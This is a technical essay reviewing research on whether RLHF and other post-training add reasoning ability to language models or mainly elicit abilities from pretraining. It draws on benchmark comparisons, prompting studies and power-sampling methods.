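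AlphaZero is a strong counterexample to the idea that little feedback means little new ability. It learned from the results of games, which follow from the rules of Go, and those rules fit on a page. Everything else came from computation. Perfect play also follows from the rules, so in a sense a perfect player contains no more information than the rules do. A small amount of feedback therefore does not limit the skills that a model can develop by practising. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning outside language often starts from a random network and still produces complex new behaviour.

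Even so, AlphaZero had two advantages that InstructGPT lacked. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, however strong the players become, whereas a reward model's predictions may be wrong for answers unlike the ones the contractors ranked. AlphaZero also always had successes to learn from, because one side won each game it played against itself, even when both sides moved at random. A language model attempting a hard proof may fail every time.

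The counterexample therefore refutes the general argument from information, but it doesn't show that preference tuning gave InstructGPT much new reasoning. If the model sometimes succeeds, the counterexample applies better to RLVR, where a program can check an unlimited number of attempts.

### What pretraining has to cover

Theorists call this last condition coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it as the average number of samples a model needs to give a best possible answer, so lower is better. In the examples above, the average is 50 for the first model and a trillion for the second.

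Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower limit on the number of samples training requires. Apart from constant factors, the limit is the smaller of exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward, and the largest ratio of an answer's probability in the ideal tuned model to its probability in the starting model. In the 2% example, the ratio is 45 and exp(R/β) is 441, so the limit is about 45. In the one-in-a-trillion example, the ratio is 900 billion and exp(R/β) is 9 trillion, so the limit is about 900 billion.

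The limit applies to computation. Foster and colleagues note that an algorithm that seeks out informative answers can learn from relatively few reward judgements even when coverage is poor. But to choose which answers to submit for judgement, it still needs an impractical number of samples or an impractical amount of other computation. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) calls this a "discovery" bottleneck and concludes that current reinforcement learning mostly improves search within regions the base model can already reach.

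That conclusion depends on the kind of reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) compares rewards for a complete answer with rewards for each correct step. When the base model does little better than guessing, the number of attempts needed to learn from complete-answer rewards can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With step-by-step rewards, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Similarly, a 20-digit code has 10²⁰ possible values, but someone who is told after each digit whether it is right needs at most 200 guesses.

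Both theorems are about simplified models in which training adjusts only the last layer, and their exponential bounds are worst cases. Clay and colleagues found a similar contrast in an actual network. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, on a single competition problem that it solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised its success rate to 10%, while giving partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%.

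They present this as evidence that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. But 4% is one try in 25, and partial credit for the steps of a known solution reveals much of that solution. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate started at 0% and stayed there with either kind of reward, although it learned to complete some of the steps. The experiment is good evidence that partial credit speeds up learning, but weaker evidence that it creates abilities from nothing.

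Good coverage at the start does not guarantee success either. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the starting model needs at most six tries on average to give the best answer. A basic form of reinforcement learning still makes that answer exponentially rare before eventually recovering it, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average reward rises while this happens.

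Training can make the best answer less likely because answers compete for probability. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and a large number of rare, worthless answers share the rest. The model gives the 0.9 answer more often, so a small training step strengthens it more than twice as much as the best one. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely. This cannot happen on a single problem with right-or-wrong rewards, because the average reward, which training raises, is then the probability of being right. It is more of a danger in preference tuning, where reward models give graded scores. A tuned model's failure to give an excellent answer is therefore weak evidence that the base model could not.

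In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how next-token prediction produces coverage. They sample answers from a source of good answers and ask what fraction the model gives at most 1/N as often as the source does. They prove that keeping this fraction low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling (drawing N answers from a model and keeping the best) to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

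Chen and colleagues' main result is that pretraining can achieve good coverage even when the model's average prediction penalty remains high. For example, if one document in 10,000 contains an unusual step, a model trained on 1,000 documents may never see it. If the model then gives the step a probability of zero, its expected penalty is infinite, but it still covers 99.99% of documents. On a reasoning task involving graphs, they also found that further training sometimes worsened coverage while prediction kept improving, so a better predictor is not always a better starting point for post-training.

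This supports the elicitation view to a limited extent, since it explains how text prediction alone could teach a model good answers that it rarely gives. But Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data contain good answers to the task reasonably often, and they see little hope of good coverage otherwise. Their theorems guarantee nothing about problems unlike those in the training text, where general reasoning matters most.

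## The same model compared before and after tuning

In theory, preference tuning could do anything from reordering familiar answers to making a one-in-a-trillion answer common. Developers have given models the same tests before and after tuning to find out what it does in practice. The results mostly support the elicitation view, but some from Nvidia are harder to reconcile with it.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

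Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The contractors also preferred the full-size InstructGPT by a wide margin, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

These wins show that tuning made GPT-3 more useful, but they don't measure reasoning. The contractors judged whether an answer was what a customer would want. They found that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often, kept to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less", and sounded more like an assistant. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A small model can learn to do all of this without being better at reasoning than a large one. Since most customers' prompts were requests for writing or ideas, few of the comparisons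 could have depended on a chain of reasoning.

Training on tasks with definite answers improved the contractors' ratings much less than training on human feedback did. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks phrased as instructions. The contractors rated the resulting models about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and preferred InstructGPT to each of them nearly 80% of the time.

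RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on SQuAD (reading comprehension), DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this effect an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced all of these declines. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the others. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

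DROP is the closest of these to a reasoning test, so the results give no sign that preference tuning improved GPT-3's reasoning. They are only weak evidence that tuning harmed it, because DROP scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer. A model that gives longer answers could lose points even if its arithmetic were just as good.

### GPT-4's exam scores

A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) bears more directly on reasoning. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%.

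The exam prompts were fair to the base model. They contained questions from a similar exam with explanations and answers, followed by the new question. The natural continuation was an explanation and then an answer letter, so the base model could write out its reasoning before it chose.

The insufficiency claim needs base models to do badly even when the prompt makes the task clear, and to do much better after preference tuning. On these exams, GPT-4 did neither. But the average hides some large changes:

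| Exam | Base GPT-4 | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Much of this variation is probably noise. Out of 60 multiple-choice questions on each exam, the tuned model got eight more right on AP Chemistry and eight fewer on AP Microeconomics. A score near 70% on a 60-question test has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

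Tuning may also have had a small real effect. On the nine exams in mathematics, statistics, physics and chemistry, the tuned model gained 4.5 points on average, while on the other 19 it lost 1.6. But the nine changes range from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 13.4, a spread too wide to rule out chance.

Neither version was good at competition mathematics. AMC questions have five options, so the base model's 20% on the AMC 12 is what guessing would produce. The tuned model scored somewhat higher on that test, but on the AMC 10, which is for younger students, it scored 24% compared with the base model's 28%. If GPT-4 lacked this kind of reasoning after pretraining, RLHF added little of it.

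OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because it had posed them as plain instructions, which it thought would give the tuned model an unfair advantage. The result therefore applies to multiple-choice questions that the models answered after writing a short explanation, and it may not hold for long proofs. Some questions had also appeared in GPT-4's training data, including 39% of those on the LSAT and 73% on AP US History. Remembering them would help both versions and could hide a difference in reasoning, although OpenAI found that removing them barely changed the tuned model's overall results.

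Tuning helped much more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over popular falsehoods, such as the idea that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. Base GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF improved GPT-4's score considerably. As with the bat-and-ball puzzle on a forum, predicting what people write favours a wrong answer here. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data included questions from the test.

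### Losses in calibration and variety

Base GPT-4 was well calibrated on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When it gave an answer a probability of 80%, that answer was right about 80% of the time. OpenAI found that post-training made its calibration much worse.

RLHF can make a model overconfident without changing which answer it prefers. Suppose a base model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, and answers like A are right 70% of the time. If the average rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3 and β is 0.2, the ideal tuned model gives A about 95%. It is still right 70% of the time when it chooses A, so its exam scores stay the same, but its probabilities are now a poor guide to when it might be wrong.

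Post-training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compare answers to open-ended questions on 25 measures of meaning, wording, structure and style. In the two post-training pipelines they followed, each model's distinctive habits appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning strengthened some and weakened others. Later stages generally brought answers closer in meaning. Across model releases from 2024 to 2026, a model's own answers also became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

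It is less clear that preference tuning always causes the loss of variety. Qiu and colleagues cite Karouzos and others, who found that the stage at which variety collapsed depended on the training data and the pipeline. They also cite Shypula and others, who found that a model can lose variety overall without losing it among its good answers. Some of a base model's variety is worthless, like GPT-3's extra story requests. Variety is also hard to measure, since the usual automatic score for similarity correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing.

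If the same narrowing affects problem solving, a test that takes one answer per problem could overstate the tuned model's advantage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, while the tuned model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The tuned model's average is higher, at 45% against 30%. But with ten tries at each problem, the base model has a 97% chance of solving each at least once, while the tuned model can still solve only the first. Findings about open-ended questions don't show that this narrowing happens in mathematics, where a problem may have only one right answer.

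### Nemotron-Cascade's gains without mathematics prompts

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that preference tuning can improve reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on reasoning generated largely by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, beginning with RLHF. Scores in mathematics and competitive programming rose after the RLHF stage, even though it excluded prompts on both subjects because the reward model was less reliable on them than an automatic check.

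The table shows the percentage scores of the 8-billion-parameter "thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning before each answer. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming contest problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as those about length.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFEval |
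|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.8 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| RLHF | 86.4 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 45.5 |
| Instruction-following RL | 85.6 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics RL | 90.2 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 84.7 |
| Code RL | 88.3 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| Software engineering RL | 88.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 83.7 |

RLHF added 3.5 points on AIME 2025, or about one more of its 30 problems solved, and 10.6 points on LiveCodeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on AIME 2025 and 9.2 on LiveCodeBench. But the smaller model's IFEval score fell by 20.8 points, so RLHF made it less able to follow exact instructions.

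Wang and colleagues think the reasoning scores rose because RLHF made the models less repetitive and wordy. A model that reaches its length limit before giving its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. During RLHF, they capped responses at 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally scored only the final summary, but if the thinking was unfinished, the reward model scored the whole response and usually scored it low. Over some 820,000 sampled responses, this put strong pressure on the model to finish.

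Several of their findings fit this explanation. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, small and medium-sized models straight after SFT did not finish 15% to 20% of their AIME answers. On LiveCodeBench, RLHF made the reasoning much shorter, while accuracy rose on problems of every difficulty, including easy ones that should not need much space. Adding mathematics prompts to RLHF in an early experiment lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, so the gain probably did not come from the reward model teaching mathematics.

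The final scores were measured with a 64,000-token limit, though, so fewer answers should have been cut off. If the newly finished answers were right as often as the others, finishing about 5% more answers would explain the whole gain on AIME 2025, and finishing about 16% more would explain the gain on LiveCodeBench. The 5% is easy to believe, but the 16% would require the SFT model to have left much of its code unfinished even with twice as many tokens.

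The next stage, instruction-following RL, shortened the model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench by another 20%, and accuracy fell slightly. Training on mathematics and code then made the reasoning longer again, and accuracy rose. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to help mainly when the model has been repeating itself or failing to finish.

Two other experiments are harder to interpret. RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced AIME 2025 scores about 3% higher than RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter one. Better judgements might have taught better reasoning, but the smaller reward model also encouraged longer answers, which could also explain the difference. In the other experiment, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that could answer with or without written reasoning did best when RLHF was split evenly between the two modes, even though the mathematics and code tests used written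 reasoning. Training on answers without written reasoning can't directly make that reasoning shorter, so something else may have carried over.

The difference in wordiness probably accounts for most of the gain in mathematics and some of the gain in code. A direct test would compare the models before and after RLHF only on problems where both finish, or make the earlier model answer when it runs out of space. Other researchers could run this test because Nvidia has released the intermediate versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. *Coopshift* (2026) has already used them to study how training affects cooperation between models.

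Wang and colleagues compared the RLHF model with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model that they had trained to imitate a much larger model's long reasoning. That training may have taught it to ramble. If so, any improvement in reasoning from RLHF could have come from repairing a problem that SFT created, and it would be weak evidence about what text prediction had left out.

The follow-up model fits this interpretation. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used better fine-tuning data and moved RLHF to a later stage. They ran it for around 30 steps instead of 800, with a KL penalty to protect the model's other abilities. They report that RLHF improved creative writing and answers to open-ended problems in mathematics and code, with no loss elsewhere. They do not describe a jump in competition scores like the earlier one.

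Partway through the reinforcement learning, they trained the current model to match the strongest earlier version in each subject. For mathematics, that was the SFT model, from before any reinforcement learning. In a trial on mathematics alone, this training raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0%, and the finished model scored 92.4%. They also warn that some training with verifiable rewards shortens reasoning and can hurt performance in mathematics, which is further evidence that shorter reasoning is not in itself an improvement.

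Other developers have used preference rewards mainly to improve how a model interacts with people. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using RLHF after training on verifiable rewards to improve instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage that uses a reward model to tune chat, style and instruction following.

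### Which stages raise reasoning scores

In the Nemotron-Cascade table, the stage that added the most points depends on the subject. The AIME 2025 score rose by 9.8 points between SFT and the finished model. Mathematics RL added 7.9 points, while the stage after RLHF reversed most of RLHF's gain. On LiveCodeBench, RLHF contributed 10.6 of the 14.7 points gained, and code RL contributed 2.9. Preference tuning can therefore raise reasoning scores.

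The 8-billion-parameter model already scored 71.6% on AIME 2025 before any RLHF. Qwen's own assistant, built on the same base model, scored 67.3% after all its training. The 8-billion-parameter model had reached most of its final score once it had learned to imitate worked reasoning.

Results for the Olmo family look similar. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's reasoning model improved at each of its three post-training stages. They say their preference data improved its reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. This is evidence in favour of preference tuning, although the data were designed to provide useful contrasts between answers and need not resemble contractors' opinions.

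Preference tuning cannot explain the much larger difference between Olmo generations. The Allen Institute's previous assistant, OLMo 2 Instruct, had also gone through SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. The 32-billion-parameter versions compare as follows:

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.9% | 78.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.2% | 96.2% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 13.3% | 80.1% |
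| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The newer model recalls fewer facts, so it did not improve simply by knowing more. The developers changed many things at once, but the most relevant changes are probably the worked reasoning in mid-training and SFT, the longer reinforcement learning, and the long reasoning the model writes before answering. OLMo 2's results show that a model can go through preference tuning and still be nearly useless at competition mathematics.

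Much of the improvement in these models came during stages that use next-token prediction, since SFT trains a model to predict the tokens of a worked solution. This is evidence that prediction as a training objective can produce strong reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that predicting ordinary text can do so, because people did not write most of these solutions. Nemotron-Cascade's came largely from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so imitation may have passed on methods that reinforcement learning found.

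### How the tests can mislead

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which correcting the prompt template improved results more than reinforcement learning did. If developers test a base model with a template meant for assistants, some of the apparent benefit of tuning comes from the model learning the template.

Extracting the answer causes a similar problem. Suppose a base model solves 70% of problems but puts only 60% of its correct answers where the marking program looks for them. It scores 42%. If tuning raises that 60% to 98% and changes nothing else, the score becomes 69%. Length limits can have the same effect. OpenAI found a bug that had cut short GPT-4's responses on the two AMC exams and had to rerun the exams.

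Exercises in the pretraining data have the opposite effect, because they raise the base model's score before tuning begins. OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. Base GPT-4 then scored 92% on the test questions with five worked examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that the base model could solve such problems, but not that it would have learned to from ordinary webpages.

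Tuning can look more effective than it is if the model's training data included the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies of models contaminated in this way, in which spurious rewards, unrelated to whether an answer was right, raised scores as much as genuine ones. The models may have been recalling answers from their training data. To avoid this in their own experiments on reinforcement learning from a base model, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the data to remove material that overlapped with pretraining and mid-training.

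GPT-4's exam comparison accounts well for the effect of the prompt, since the prompt included examples that showed the base model what to do. It accounts less well for the effect of the training data, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

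## Reasoning drawn from base models without changing their weights

Tuning changes a model's weights, so when the tuned version scores higher, it is hard to tell how much of the ability was there before. Prompting and sampling methods avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged. If they get a base model to solve problems it failed before, the ability came from pretraining, the prompt or the sampling method rather than from post-training, and anyone can inspect the prompt and the sampling method.

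### Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020 as a model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. This few-shot prompting worked poorly on problems with several steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and others got much better results with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include the intermediate steps.

A chain-of-thought prompt might begin: "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils. How many are left? 3 boxes of 12 is 36. 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is 31." An ordinary few-shot prompt would leave out the two sentences of working. The prompt ends with a new question. The model continues the pattern by writing out steps, and each step helps it predict the next.

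Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model continue, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the next number as the model's answer. Their best-known results are for text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, so they are evidence about a tuned model, but they also tested PaLM, an untuned Google model with 540 billion parameters. MultiArith, like GSM8K, is a collection of school mathematics problems.

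| Model | MultiArith, plain | MultiArith, step by step | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 17.7% | 78.7% | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| PaLM 540B (untuned) | 25.5% | 66.1% | 12.5% | 43.0% |

On GSM8K, the untuned model, PaLM, gained as much as the tuned one. The tuned model gained more on MultiArith, but the two models differ in many other ways, so tuning may not be the reason. When Kojima and colleagues also sampled several solutions from PaLM and took the most common answer, its GSM8K score rose to 70.1%, without further training or any examples. They report that the original GPT-3 improved too, but only at large sizes.

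### Branching on the first token

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested base models without a request to reason such as "Let's think step by step." They gave the models only a question, in the format "Q: [question] A:". Greedy decoding, the usual method, takes the most probable token at every position. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each.

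One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. PaLM 2's greedy answer was $60. The tenth most probable opening led to an answer that began "We can calculate", showed the arithmetic and reached the correct total of $64. The most common of the ten answers was still $60, so a majority vote would have failed.

Wang and Zhou chose among the ten responses by measuring the gap in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. The gap was 0.029 for the $60 answer from greedy decoding and 0.994 for the $64 answer. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the responses with the largest gap contained written reasoning, although the prompts had not asked for it.

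Chain-of-thought decoding raised the largest PaLM 2 base model's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. The instruction-tuned version of the same size scored 67.8% with greedy decoding, so the change in decoding closed about 86% of the gap. The same method raised the smaller Mistral-7B from 9.9% to 25.1%, closing about 71% of the gap to the tuned version's 31.2%. A step-by-step prompt with greedy decoding raised the untuned PaLM 2 model to 75.1%, above the tuned model's score without such a prompt. On school arithmetic, these results are close to what the elicitation view predicts.

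The method also helped with questions such as whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even year. PaLM 2's greedy answers were right 57% of the time, little better than guessing. Chain-of-thought decoding, which favours answers that state the year first, raised this to 95%. The model could recall the birth year and tell odd from even, but it seldom combined the two steps unless it wrote the year down.

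On artificial tasks, the gains shrank quickly as the number of steps grew. When a puzzle described two possible flips of a coin and asked which side was up, chain-of-thought decoding raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 70% to 94%. Accuracy with this method was only 57% for three flips and 55% for four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model would go through the flips one by one but make mistakes about which side was up. It also tended to evaluate longer arithmetic expressions from left to right instead of in the correct order. Wang and Zhou found correct reasoning among the ten answers mostly when a task took one or two steps, and they connect this to how common such problems are in pretraining text.

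### URIAL and its token analysis

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to replace all of post-training with one fixed prompt, which they call URIAL. Its 1,011 tokens begin by introducing a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and by asking for answers that are helpful, honest, well structured and safe. Three example questions follow, each with an answer:

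- What is the best way to torture a friend who stole my money?
- How can a detective get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights?
- What are some common types of renewable energy?

Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited the question, and a closing summary. The first answer is a refusal with a suggestion to talk to someone. The prompt is the same for every user question.

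They then put 1,000 varied requests to base models with this prompt and to tuned versions of the same models. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. These are the grades for helpfulness:

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.57 | 4.36 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 (SFT and RLHF) |

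URIAL also averaged higher across all six qualities with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. With Llama-2-7B it averaged slightly lower, mainly because the tuned model's answers were safer. A different set of three examples worked equally well. Prompting therefore brought these models closer to their tuned versions than it brought GPT-3 to InstructGPT. GPT-3 stayed well behind InstructGPT even with examples in its prompt.

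These grades are good evidence that a base model can act as an assistant without tuning, but weak evidence about reasoning. Llama-2-7B scored 4.22 for helpfulness with URIAL's examples but only 3.32 with examples answered in a plain style, which also made its answers less than half as long. Neither set of examples contained much that would help with the test questions, so most of the difference in score must come from style and length. URIAL did worst on mathematics and code, where OpenAI's models were clearly ahead, and Lin and colleagues accept that those subjects may still need tuning.

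Their second experiment compared a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its base model token by token. The tuned model answered the 1,000 requests by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. It ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions, second or third at 14.5%, and lower at 7.8%. The lower-ranked tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". When the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", the base model ranked that token first too. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

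Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But each comparison uses the tuned model's answer up to that point, so the base model always continues from a good beginning that it might not have written. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and the base model is given each of them before the next comparison. The count also weights all tokens equally, although one wrong token, such as a plus sign instead of a minus, can ruin a solution.

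Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, which raised its average success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, yet it raised the success rate to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from training. In the successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three-quarters of the replacements were changes to ordinary words, and few were conspicuous pauses such as "Wait".

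So a base model and a tuned model can agree on 96% of tokens and still differ greatly in how many problems they solve. Zhang and colleagues studied RLVR, not chat tuning, so their result does not show that Llama-2-7B-Chat's 7.8% includes improvements in reasoning, only that the percentage cannot settle the question. Their result also partly supports the elicitation view, since the base model wrote the other 96% of those solutions itself.

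### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning without any training. They started from the idea that RLVR mostly sharpens a model's distribution, making its more probable answers more probable still. If so, sampling from a sharpened distribution should have a similar effect. They define the power distribution by raising the probability of every complete text x to a power α and dividing by the total, Z:

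p_α(x) = p₀(x)^α / Z

At α = 4, the value they use, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that this is also the ideal result of RLHF when the reward is β(α − 1) ln p₀(x). This reward depends only on the base model's probabilities, not on human judgements or correct answers.

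Lowering the temperature is a common way to sharpen a model's output. It raises the next-token probabilities to a power and rescales them at each position. This differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts, because it ignores how the probability divides among later continuations. Suppose a solution can open with A or B. A leads to a single continuation, and the whole text has a probability of 40%. B leads to three continuations, and each whole text has a probability of 20%. The base model therefore opens with B 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature increases that share, even though the most probable text opens with A.

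With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights B by 0.6⁴ and A by 0.4⁴, so it opens with B about 84% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution weights B by 3 × 0.2⁴ and A by 0.4⁴, so it opens with A about 84% of the time. Karan and Du think the power distribution suits reasoning because a bad step may look plausible but lead to many continuations that are all improbable.

Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities:

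1. Write a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end.
3. Accept the rewrite x′ in place of the current text x with probability min(1, [p₀(x′)/p₀(x)]^α × g(x|x′)/g(x′|x)), where g(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attempts, then write the next block.

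If proposals in both directions were equally probable, a rewrite half as probable as the current text would have a 1 in 16 chance of being accepted, and a more probable one would always be accepted.

Karan and Du compared the results with those from GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, which they ran on mathematics problems. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and the version of GPQA they used has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

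| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RLVR | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
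| After RLVR | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from RLVR for the first model and 86% for the second. Low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, so the more elaborate part of the method contributed less than lowering the temperature did. Power sampling beat RLVR on programming, but the RLVR training had covered only mathematics, and a score on 164 tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The differences on GPQA are also within sampling error.

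The most striking result is for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after RLVR. This is poor evidence for the elicitation view, because Microsoft had already tuned the model to follow instructions and RLVR had made it worse at programming than it was before the run.

Rewriting makes the method generate about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of attempts per block, T the length of the answer and B the length of a block. With N = 10 and B = 192, the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens takes 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.8 times as many. With the same settings, an answer ten times as long would take 88 times as many tokens as sampling it ordinarily. Training requires a great deal of computation, but only once, whereas this method requires the extra computation for every question.

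### Later tests of power sampling

Several groups have since made the method faster, so its gains on standard tests do not depend on one team's code. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting where the model is uncertain. They report speeds up to 12.6 times the original's, and 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version without repeated rewriting that cuts the delay more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidate answers in parallel and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

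The explanation for the gains has held up less well. Talwar and colleagues found that, with a realistic amount of computation, these samplers do not come close to the power distribution. Karan and Du's procedure behaves much like a search that accepts any change that makes the answer more probable. Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder search, which generates 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

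Training the same base model to match the power distribution more faithfully made its answers uselessly short. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the power distribution favours short answers. The samplers seem to work partly because they don't accurately match the power distribution, which is their stated target. This matters little for the elicitation view, since a crude search through probable answers also relies only on what the base model learned in pretraining.

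A more serious limit is that probable answers need not be correct. Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball puzzle with 10 cents, which is wrong, 60% of the time and with 5 cents, which is right, 40% of the time, always in the same words. At α = 4, the power distribution raises the wrong answer's share to about 84%. Sharpening can also harm methods that compare many answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, report that it lowered the accuracy of majority voting by up to 18.5 percentage points because the samples concentrated on too few lines of reasoning.

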